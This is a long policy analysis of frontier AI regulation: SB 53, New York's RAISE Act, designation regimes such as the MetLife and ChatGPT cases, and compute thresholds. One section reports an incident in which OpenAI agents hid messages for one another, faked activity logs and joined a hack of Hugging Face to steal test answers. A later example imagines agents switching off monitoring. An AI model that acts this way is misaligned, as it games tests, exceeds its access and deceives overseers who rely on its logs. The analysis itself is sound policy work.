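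California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, so "illusion" is a little too strong. The gap is in reports of a danger that breaks no law, which SB 53 protects only when they come from covered employees. Those employees get strong protection in court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

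### Revising the thresholds

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult academics, industry and open-source developers, consider thresholds used elsewhere, and ask how well each definition would meet three practical aims:

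- developers can tell before training or release whether it covers them;
- working out the answer is simple;
- outsiders can verify it.

These criteria favour compute and revenue over capability. The department might still recommend adding a capability test, for instance to cover a small developer whose model had turned out to be dangerous.

The department can only advise on the definitions, and changing them takes a new law. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figures itself, and an earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general power to adjust which developers it covered. Leaving the decision to legislators gives it more democratic authority, but a threshold could be out of date for a year or more before they act. The legislature expected this problem, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require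 further legislation.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's own framework required models at that level to have safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people or hiding their abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

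*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cybersecurity risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

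The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The ambiguity would give OpenAI only limited help. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards whenever the cybersecurity risk was high, OpenAI would have violated the law even if it had honestly misread the framework, though the honest mistake might reduce the penalty.

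The dispute also gives companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law asks companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and change it as needed. A developer that wrote "we will apply appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to catch breaking its plan than one that named its safeguards.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation and does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint since.

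### The incident that was not reportable

That summer's escape by OpenAI agents showed how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, in effect to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI set them. Yet Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

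The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three would not cover a hack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth fits better. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and that test was not obviously designed to elicit faked logs. If the exclusion did not apply, the state would have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official could reasonably have decided that it did, because hundreds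 of agents were acting together outside their test environment.

SB 1047 had a broader definition, which covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Such an incident could involve a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He may well be right, although OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had increased.

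The lack of audits may matter more. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could investigate the incident only because OpenAI let them. They could examine only 18 days, although the company had detected irregular activity weeks earlier. They also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards or its response had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to unredacted material, but would have visited only once a year and might not have found the weakness in the test environment in time.

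Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the hack. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI then asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Extending the reporting duty to serious escapes that hurt nobody would be an obvious first change, because a report is most useful before anyone has been hurt.

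California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and lets government check what they claim. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this general approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to know which detailed rules will work, so a law should first produce evidence about the risks. But they also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that officials learn enough about serious incidents. The law relies much more on trust than on verification, since it gives officials no power to test a model and requires no outside audit.

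### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also used a different trigger, defining a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The bill also covered a smaller model trained on a larger one's output if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million.

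Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators. The final amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. A start-up with no revenue that had spent $150 million on compute would have been a large developer under the original bill but is not one now. An established company that trained a model above 10^26 operations for $80 million now counts as a large developer, although it would have fallen below the original spending threshold. The original test was probably the better measure of who builds powerful models, but outsiders can check revenue more easily.

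The two states' laws now have the same compute and revenue thresholds. The main differences, mostly set out in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), are:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
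| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours, with a report to the new office still due within 72 |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| New duties by regulation | No general power | The office may add reporting and publication duties |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's shorter deadline is also harder to postpone. Suppose a company notices on 1 March that its agents have switched off some monitoring. By 5 March it has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and it finishes its inquiry on 20 March. In New York it must report the incident by 8 March. In California it could argue that it only "discovered" the incident on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April.

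But New York uses the same four kinds of incident, so its deadline would not have made the Hugging Face hack any more reportable. The new office has the power to add reporting duties, which could close this gap.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners. Under the amendment as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but it does not have to wait for approval. It would also have to pay a share of the cost of administering the Act, so the supervising office would not depend entirely on the state budget. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file.

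The amendment sharply cut the other penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the attorney general could originally have sought $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. As in California, the main penalties apply only to large developers.

The Act also shares the main weakness of California's law, which is that each company writes its own framework. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which might rule out the vaguest promises. A further bill would address the weakness directly by having the new office set minimum standards for the frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. According to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), the bill went to a Senate committee in May 2026.

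The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's law with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

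### Federal bills and the override of state laws

The federal government has opposed this state legislation but has not replaced it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that President Trump tried to take control of AI regulation from the states by executive order in December, just over a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

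On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

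Not requiring licences would make evaluators easier to find, which matters because there are few, but nobody would exclude those who are incompetent or too close to the companies they assess. Under the court test in Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous and that the danger is imminent. That could be very difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence. SB 1047 instead made the developer responsible for not releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

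The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Depending on its wording, the clause might replace only the state rules on incident reports, or it could also remove the safety frameworks and whistleblower protections.

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the state laws on frontier models. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January. The White House's agreement with six AI companies is voluntary and leaves both laws in place.

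Supporters of a federal law argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. Wiley describes New York's law as another unique state standard, in tension with the administration's wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws. So far the extra burden looks modest, because New York copied California's definitions and much of its text. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both states' deadlines, though it must send two reports. The differences could grow if New York's office uses its power to add duties.

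California and New York can each designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and developers may then follow that standard instead. A developer that opts for the federal standard and breaks it also violates state law. New York would still require a copy of each report, so its officials would not have to rely on a federal agency to learn of an incident.

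## Designating companies by name

Under SB 53, developers work out for themselves whether they are above the thresholds, and no official has to announce the result. Some other laws require an authority to name the company or service in a formal decision. Customers and researchers can then see who has the stricter duties and when they begin, but the company can also challenge the decision in court. MetLife won such a challenge against American financial regulators, and Meta won one against the European Commission.

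### MetLife and the council's reasons

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. Size alone brings a large bank under the Federal Reserve's stricter supervision, but insurers and other financial companies come under it only if the council designates them. The council must give a company notice, reasons and a chance for a hearing. The company can then challenge the decision in federal court, which may overturn it only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that the council did not reason properly.

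The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, saying that "material financial distress" there could threaten the country's financial stability. Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation in March 2016. Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) explains that she considered the company eligible for designation but the process "fatally flawed".

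One flaw was that the council had not followed its own guidance. Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, points out that the council had formally defined the test's key terms years earlier and then departed from two of its definitions. For example, the council had promised to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered what would follow.

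The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, the judge reasoned that without knowing the costs, the council could not know whether designation did much more harm than good. Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) connects this part of the ruling to a then-recent Supreme Court precedent on weighing costs and benefits.

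The ruling on guidance seems right, since published criteria are of little use to a company if officials can ignore them. But it also gives regulators a reason to write vague guidance, to avoid losing in court. The ruling on costs is more debatable. A company can put a price on extra staff and audits, but nobody can calculate the benefit of having avoided a financial crisis. An AI regulator that had to weigh the cost of testing against a small chance of catastrophe would have the same problem.

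According to Wikipedia's entry *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the government appealed but settled the case in January 2018, under a new administration. So no higher court decided whether Collyer was right about costs. If a company can afford a long case, the officials who designated it may leave office before the case ends.

### GE Capital's release

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, left the list by shrinking. The council had designated it in July 2013, which brought Federal Reserve supervision and stricter capital and liquidity requirements, as American Banker reports. General Electric then decided to sell most of the business. By the time it left the list, GE Capital had divested roughly $272 billion, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

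The procedure was quick. According to the US Treasury's announcement, GE Capital made its written request on 31 March 2016 and the council voted on 28 June, 89 days later. Meanwhile, staff met the company and consulted three of its regulators, including one in Britain. The council gave GE Capital a detailed statement of its reasons and published an explanation. It must review every designation each year, so a company does not have to persuade officials to reopen its case.

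GE Capital's release was a success for designation, because the company removed the danger that had put it on the list. But the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, called the restructuring "radical surgery" and asked whether something less drastic would have been enough. The council judges each company separately, so no company can look up how much it would have to sell to be released.

An AI developer would find it harder than a finance company would to get off the list by shrinking. A finance company can sell its loans, but a developer that deletes a dangerous model still has the staff and methods to train another. A regulator might reasonably keep such a developer on the list until it had given up training such models.

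The council released the insurer AIG from its list in 2017 and the last remaining company, the insurer Prudential, in 2018. It still had the legal power to designate companies.

### Very large platforms and search engines

Unlike the American council, which relies on judgement, the EU's Digital Services Act uses a numerical threshold to designate online services. An online platform or search engine enters the strictest tier if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services report their own user numbers, and the Commission then designates those that meet the threshold.

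The Commission publishes the names of the services it designates. Hajdari (2026) counts 28 in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. But the Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that the AI Act requires. User numbers are easier to publish than training compute because they reveal little about how a company builds its product.

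Designation is not a finding that a company has done anything wrong. It starts a four-month countdown to extra duties, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises. The company must:

- assess the systemic risks of its service, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children;
- take measures to reduce those risks;
- pay for independent audits and set up an independent compliance body;
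- explain its algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data;
- offer recommendations that do not depend on profiling the user;
- publish an archive of its advertisements;
- pay the Commission an annual fee for supervision.

The European Commission's audit rules call for an audit at least once a year. Auditors need a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that they have not missed any misstatements.

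Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Hajdari puts the total so far at about €870 million: €550 million for AliExpress and €200 million for Temu, both over illegal goods, and €120 million for X over content moderation and transparency.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier on 31 August 2026, when the Commission classed it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties do not apply yet (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

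The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI reported that the function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that this figure covers only some of ChatGPT's users, because not every conversation involves a web search. They consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

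The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* gives an example of how narrow the coverage may be. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the stricter duties should apply. If the user then discusses whom to vote for, those duties may not apply, although that conversation could easily include misinformation.

OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one. Their argument is good when the risk is election misinformation, because a user can move from search results to advice without leaving the page. It is weaker when the risk is that a teenager who never searches for anything becomes emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told Politico that such risks fall outside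 its strongest obligations.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, but platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. The Next Web argues that this label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were other people's content that OpenAI only hosted. That would have been odd, because ChatGPT generates the answers itself.

The Commission took just under a year to decide. The user threshold was simple to apply, but officials first had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. The legislators who passed the Act in 2022 had not planned for chatbots.

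Even with these limits, outsiders should learn more about ChatGPT as a result of the designation. Approved researchers will be able to request data on systemic risks, for instance to study how ChatGPT chooses its sources. OpenAI recently announced that it would introduce advertisements across Europe, and it will have to publish an archive of them.

### Challenging a designation

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed how the Commission had counted its users. It sells its own goods and hosts other sellers, but only the hosting makes it an online platform. The site had more than 83 million monthly users, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million counted, a figure it based on the other sellers' share of sales.

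The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that Zalando lost because it could not tell which users had seen information from other sellers, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen it. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the party with the data, but a company with poor records may end up in the stricter tier.

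Amazon challenged the threshold itself and lost in November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), the judges accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to run its business, but considered the interference justified. They found that sorting platforms by user numbers was not arbitrary, because a platform with more than 45 million users can expose many people to illegal content.

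The same reasoning would not apply directly to a compute threshold. More users mean more people exposed, but legislators would need evidence that more compute means more danger. They would probably need little, since the judges gave the EU's legislators "broad discretion".

Amazon and Zalando both appealed, and Peers lists the appeals as pending in February 2026. They had to comply in the meantime. Amazon won a temporary order delaying its advertising archive, but the EU's highest court overturned it. Zalando waited more than two years and four months for its first ruling, so the right to sue did little to protect it from the cost of compliance.

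Other disputes concern user numbers and notification. Biometric Update reports that Pornhub gave a user number below the threshold, but the Commission considered it unreliable and used estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic measurement company. Pornhub wants officials to examine Similarweb's data as closely as its own. That is a fair request, although a regulator needs some alternative to self-reported figures. In a challenge to the fine over X, the applicant argues that the Commission never validly notified it of a designation, according to a notice on EUR-Lex. An authority that designates part of a corporate group has to address the designation to the right legal entity.

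Meta had more success by challenging the Commission's reasons. The case arose under the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law that lets the Commission designate powerful companies as "gatekeepers". SCL's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace* (2026) reports that Meta changed its Marketplace service at the end of July 2023, weeks before the designation. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years and did not analyse the changes. The court annulled the designation for Marketplace but upheld it for Messenger.

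Zalando and Amazon lost when they disputed the count and the law, whereas MetLife and Meta won because officials had not explained their decisions properly. A numerical threshold means officials have less to explain, but they still have to give reasons. An AI regulator would have to take particular care over recent changes, because a developer might replace its main model while officials were still writing the decision.

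### Leaving by falling below a number

The Digital Services Act offers a much more predictable way out of designation than the one GE Capital used. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms* reports that the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, another pornography site, because it had stayed below the user threshold for a full year. According to CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre, the extra duties end four months after such a decision, while the general duties continue under a national regulator.

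The one-year wait stops a service from moving in and out of the tier whenever its audience changes, but it also means that a service can keep its duties for a year after it stops meeting the test. Stripchat thinks it never met the test. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that the site was still asking judges to annul the original decision after it was released from the tier.

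A compute threshold has no such natural exit, because a company's past training runs do not shrink. On a literal reading of SB 53, a company that once trained a model above the threshold remains a frontier developer even if it later deletes that model and makes only small ones. It can leave the upper tier if its revenue falls far enough, but lower revenue is little evidence that its work has become safer.

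### Regulating the company

The designation of ChatGPT covers a service, so it has little effect on how OpenAI guards its algorithms or tests unreleased models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan address such gaps by arguing for regulating the company as a whole.

Their illustrative trigger, spending of more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general AI, has several advantages:

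- It does not depend on how the company trains its models. Moving work from the main training run to reinforcement learning would not change the total.
- A company's test results cannot move it into the tier, so it has no reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities.
- A company can usually tell from its budget, before any training begins, whether the rules will apply.
- A start-up that spends $1.5 billion of investors' money and sells nothing is covered, whereas it would escape SB 53's revenue test.

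The best objection is the California working group's point about small but influential firms like DeepSeek. A spending test copes with them better than a count of employees does, but not completely. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing for a model with 10^26 operations costs about $139 million:

7 × $139 million = $973 million

A company that spent very little on staff and experiments could therefore train seven such models in a year and stay below $1 billion. As with SB 1047's cost test, the number of models would rise as computing became cheaper, unless legislators lowered the dollar amount.

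The spending would also be hard to count. Suppose a large technology company spends $3 billion a year on AI research, including work on film recommendations, self-driving cars and a general-purpose model. It might attribute $900 million to the model and stay out of the tier. A regulator could follow the Zalando ruling and count the whole $3 billion unless the company could separate the costs. That would encourage companies to keep clear accounts, but it could also bring in firms that do little work on general AI, which the test was meant to exclude.

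A regulator with the power to designate a developer below $1 billion could cover a future company like DeepSeek. It would then need to explain why that developer was dangerous, and the MetLife ruling suggests how closely an American court might examine the explanation.

### The White House accord

The US government has so far asked leading developers for promises instead of designating them. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

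Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, oddly a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

These steps resemble the duties of a stricter tier, and the outside audits go further than SB 53. But the accord is voluntary, and no authority designated the six companies under a legal test. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU's code of practice, are not among the six, so the December deadline does not apply to them. Zalando and Amazon, by contrast, had to comply with the Digital Services Act while they were suing over it.

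A company that ignored the accord would not break a law just by doing so, but it might break one indirectly. For example, a large developer that misreported what its auditors had found about catastrophic risk could face a penalty under SB 53.

A voluntary accord is quicker than legislation, and companies don't need a right of appeal against a promise they chose to make. But they may not be choosing freely when the government seeking the accord is also an important customer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates.

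### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over military use of the company's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government refused any restrictions.

This kind of designation is a procurement exclusion, which lets the government keep a supplier's products out of certain contracts. It adds no safety duties, so Anthropic does not have to write technical documentation, test a model or hire an auditor because of it. The company can still sell Claude to other customers, and the designation would not reduce any danger to them.

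Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results:

| | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court |
| Decision under review | A parallel designation under a different law | The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation |
| Result | Unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Upheld by two votes to one |

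The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has reason to worry about a supplier that could change a system it relies on. But that argument applies to any developer that keeps control of its models, so it does not explain very well why the government singled out one that had just asked for limits on their use.

Because the two designations rest on different laws, one can be lawful even if the other is not. One court has found that the government punished Anthropic for its speech, while another has let a similar exclusion stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the September ruling was still in force in mid-November. By December, the White House counted Anthropic among the six companies that had promised to strengthen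 their safety work.

Article 59 of the Chinese draft, which would put foreign companies on the negative list by name, carries a similar risk of retaliation. This risk is greatest when officials can name a company on broad grounds such as national security and are also in a dispute with it. A fixed threshold makes retaliation harder, since the Commission could not easily designate a company it disliked if that company had fewer than 45 million users. Where a law has to rely on judgement, it could at least give the decision to a body that does not buy from the company, and require that body to publish its reasons.

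## Which developers each trigger catches and misses

Three invented developers show how much a developer's tier depends on the law's trigger:

- A laboratory trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, offers it to the public worldwide as a chatbot and earns $5 billion a year.
- A biology firm with 20 employees takes the open 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and trains it further, with 10^23 FLOP, to design proteins. It sells the result to research institutes.
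- A software company sells a small classifier that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject". A recruiter confirms each decision.

The classifier has 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of old applications. By the usual formula, training took 6 × 10^17 FLOP. The EU's compute threshold is about 17 million times higher.

### The three developers under each law

The table shows whether each developer would enter the stricter tier.

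| Law or draft | Laboratory | Biology firm | Classifier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: 2023 model law, negative list | Undetermined, no list exists | Undetermined, no list exists | Undetermined, no list exists |
| China: 2024 draft, critical AI | Undetermined, no compute figure | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| China: Zhejiang draft, test of fit | Undetermined | Undetermined | High-impact task, duties undetermined |
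| China: generative AI rules in force | Yes, if it offers the chatbot to the public there | No | No |
| EU: high-risk uses, from December 2027 | No | No | Yes |
| EU: systemic risk | Yes | No, unless its training significantly changes the model's risk | No |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Only if its search service has 45 million monthly users | No | No |
| South Korea: high-impact uses | No | Probably not | Not under the guideline, because a recruiter decides |
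| South Korea: compute | Probably | No | No |
| California | Yes | No | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes | No | No |

The laboratory easily exceeds the compute and revenue thresholds. Its model's training compute is 30 times the EU's threshold and three times the others, and its revenue is ten times the cut-off in California and New York. The classifier company falls in the tier only where a law defines the tier by listing uses.

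The biology firm is more worrying. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, its extra training cost about $139,000 and used 0.26 percent of the compute that went into the original model. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 percent, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the new model could help someone make a pathogen, no list or compute threshold in force would have required the firm to check for that before selling it.

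The original developer's precautions might not help either. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data is an effective safeguard for open protein models, but that fine-tuning may undo it.

The result for the biology firm also depends on which model it started from. California adds the compute used in the original training to the compute used in any later fine-tuning. On a literal reading, if the firm had adapted an open model trained with just over 10^26 operations, it would have become a frontier developer after spending the same $139,000.

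A 2023 US executive order from President Biden, which his successor revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^23 operations on primarily biological sequence data. That trigger would also have missed the biology firm, because its model used exactly 10^23 operations and trained mostly on ordinary text.

Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, doubt that a compute threshold works well for specialised biological tools. These tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a large number of research groups. Data quality also matters more for what such tools can do.

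### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a trigger for general-purpose models by linking it to risk through three correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text. Lower loss tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, either through misuse or because more people rely on it when it fails. They accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

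They still prefer training compute as a first filter, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so it can protect the model from theft during training as well as afterwards. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. Compute also rises with a developer's spending. On fairly optimistic assumptions about chip prices, they estimate that the compute costs about $7 million for a model trained with 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one trained with 10^26, so a developer above either threshold can probably afford some compliance costs.

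They also argue that developers cannot easily avoid a compute threshold. A company that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test might train its model to do badly on the test while keeping the capability. But if it halves its compute without changing its methods, it gets a weaker model. The argument is convincing only for large cuts. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could stay under a 10^26 threshold by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25, which would save a tenth of the cost and lose very little capability.

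Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure behind a threshold, the lighter the duties should be for developers above it. A compute threshold can reasonably determine who must notify the government, test a model and take basic security precautions, but it should not determine which safeguards the model finally needs.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that if a law only requires developers to register, a badly placed threshold means that some companies do more paperwork than legislators intended. Until governments can evaluate AI systems well, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies. Even a sceptical commentary, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, accepts thresholds for getting the leading companies to talk to the government for a while, but rejects them for rules that impose real costs.

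### The case against compute

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, which based a primer for policymakers on her essay.

She observes that no policy using 10^25 or 10^26 explains why the figure is not higher or lower. Doing so would require predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record at this. She also points out that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below either threshold.

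Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Better data and training methods account for much of the change.

That evidence is a weaker argument against compute thresholds than it looks, because it measures models by parameter count. A small model trained on a huge amount of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. The comparisons also set newer models against older ones, so they show that methods improve, which Heim and Koessler accept, but not that a developer using today's methods can cut compute without getting a less capable model. By contrast, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observes that the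 most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for, but the two sides agree on more than that suggests. Hooker objects to treating compute as a measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler defend it only as a way to decide who deserves a closer look. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would base rules on bias in hiring, for instance, on how people use a system, as the EU does with the classifier company.

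Their main disagreement is about how fast compute is losing its value as a guide. Heim and Koessler expected a gradual decline. They cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. Even a 20-fold gain would make an enhanced model trained with 10^25 FLOP perform like an unenhanced one trained with 2 × 10^26, twice California's threshold.

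Their advice to count only the main training run is now out of date. They gave it because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute and, with one exception, no more than about 14 percent. The later stages of training have since grown, so the EU and California were right to count them.

### Distillation, run-time reasoning and falling prices

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the 405-billion-parameter model wrote. Under the EU's counting rules:

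6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) + 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The student model's counted training compute is 35 percent of the EU's threshold, because the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP spent on training its teacher does not count. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a student nearly as capable as its teacher could still fall under the EU's capability test. The Commission would first have to notice the model and designate it.

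Run-time reasoning is a bigger problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computing during use might make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it. Beyond some point, though, extra computing helps little without further research on how to use it.

If the threshold also counted run-time compute, a developer would not know its tier until customers had used the model, because the total would depend on how each customer used it. The same model could be below the threshold for a customer drafting emails and above it for one running ten thousand attempts to break into a network.

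Falling prices make heavy run-time use affordable. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They found the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, at different dates over three years. The average drop was 47 percent a quarter:

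1 ÷ (1 − 0.47)^4 ≈ 13

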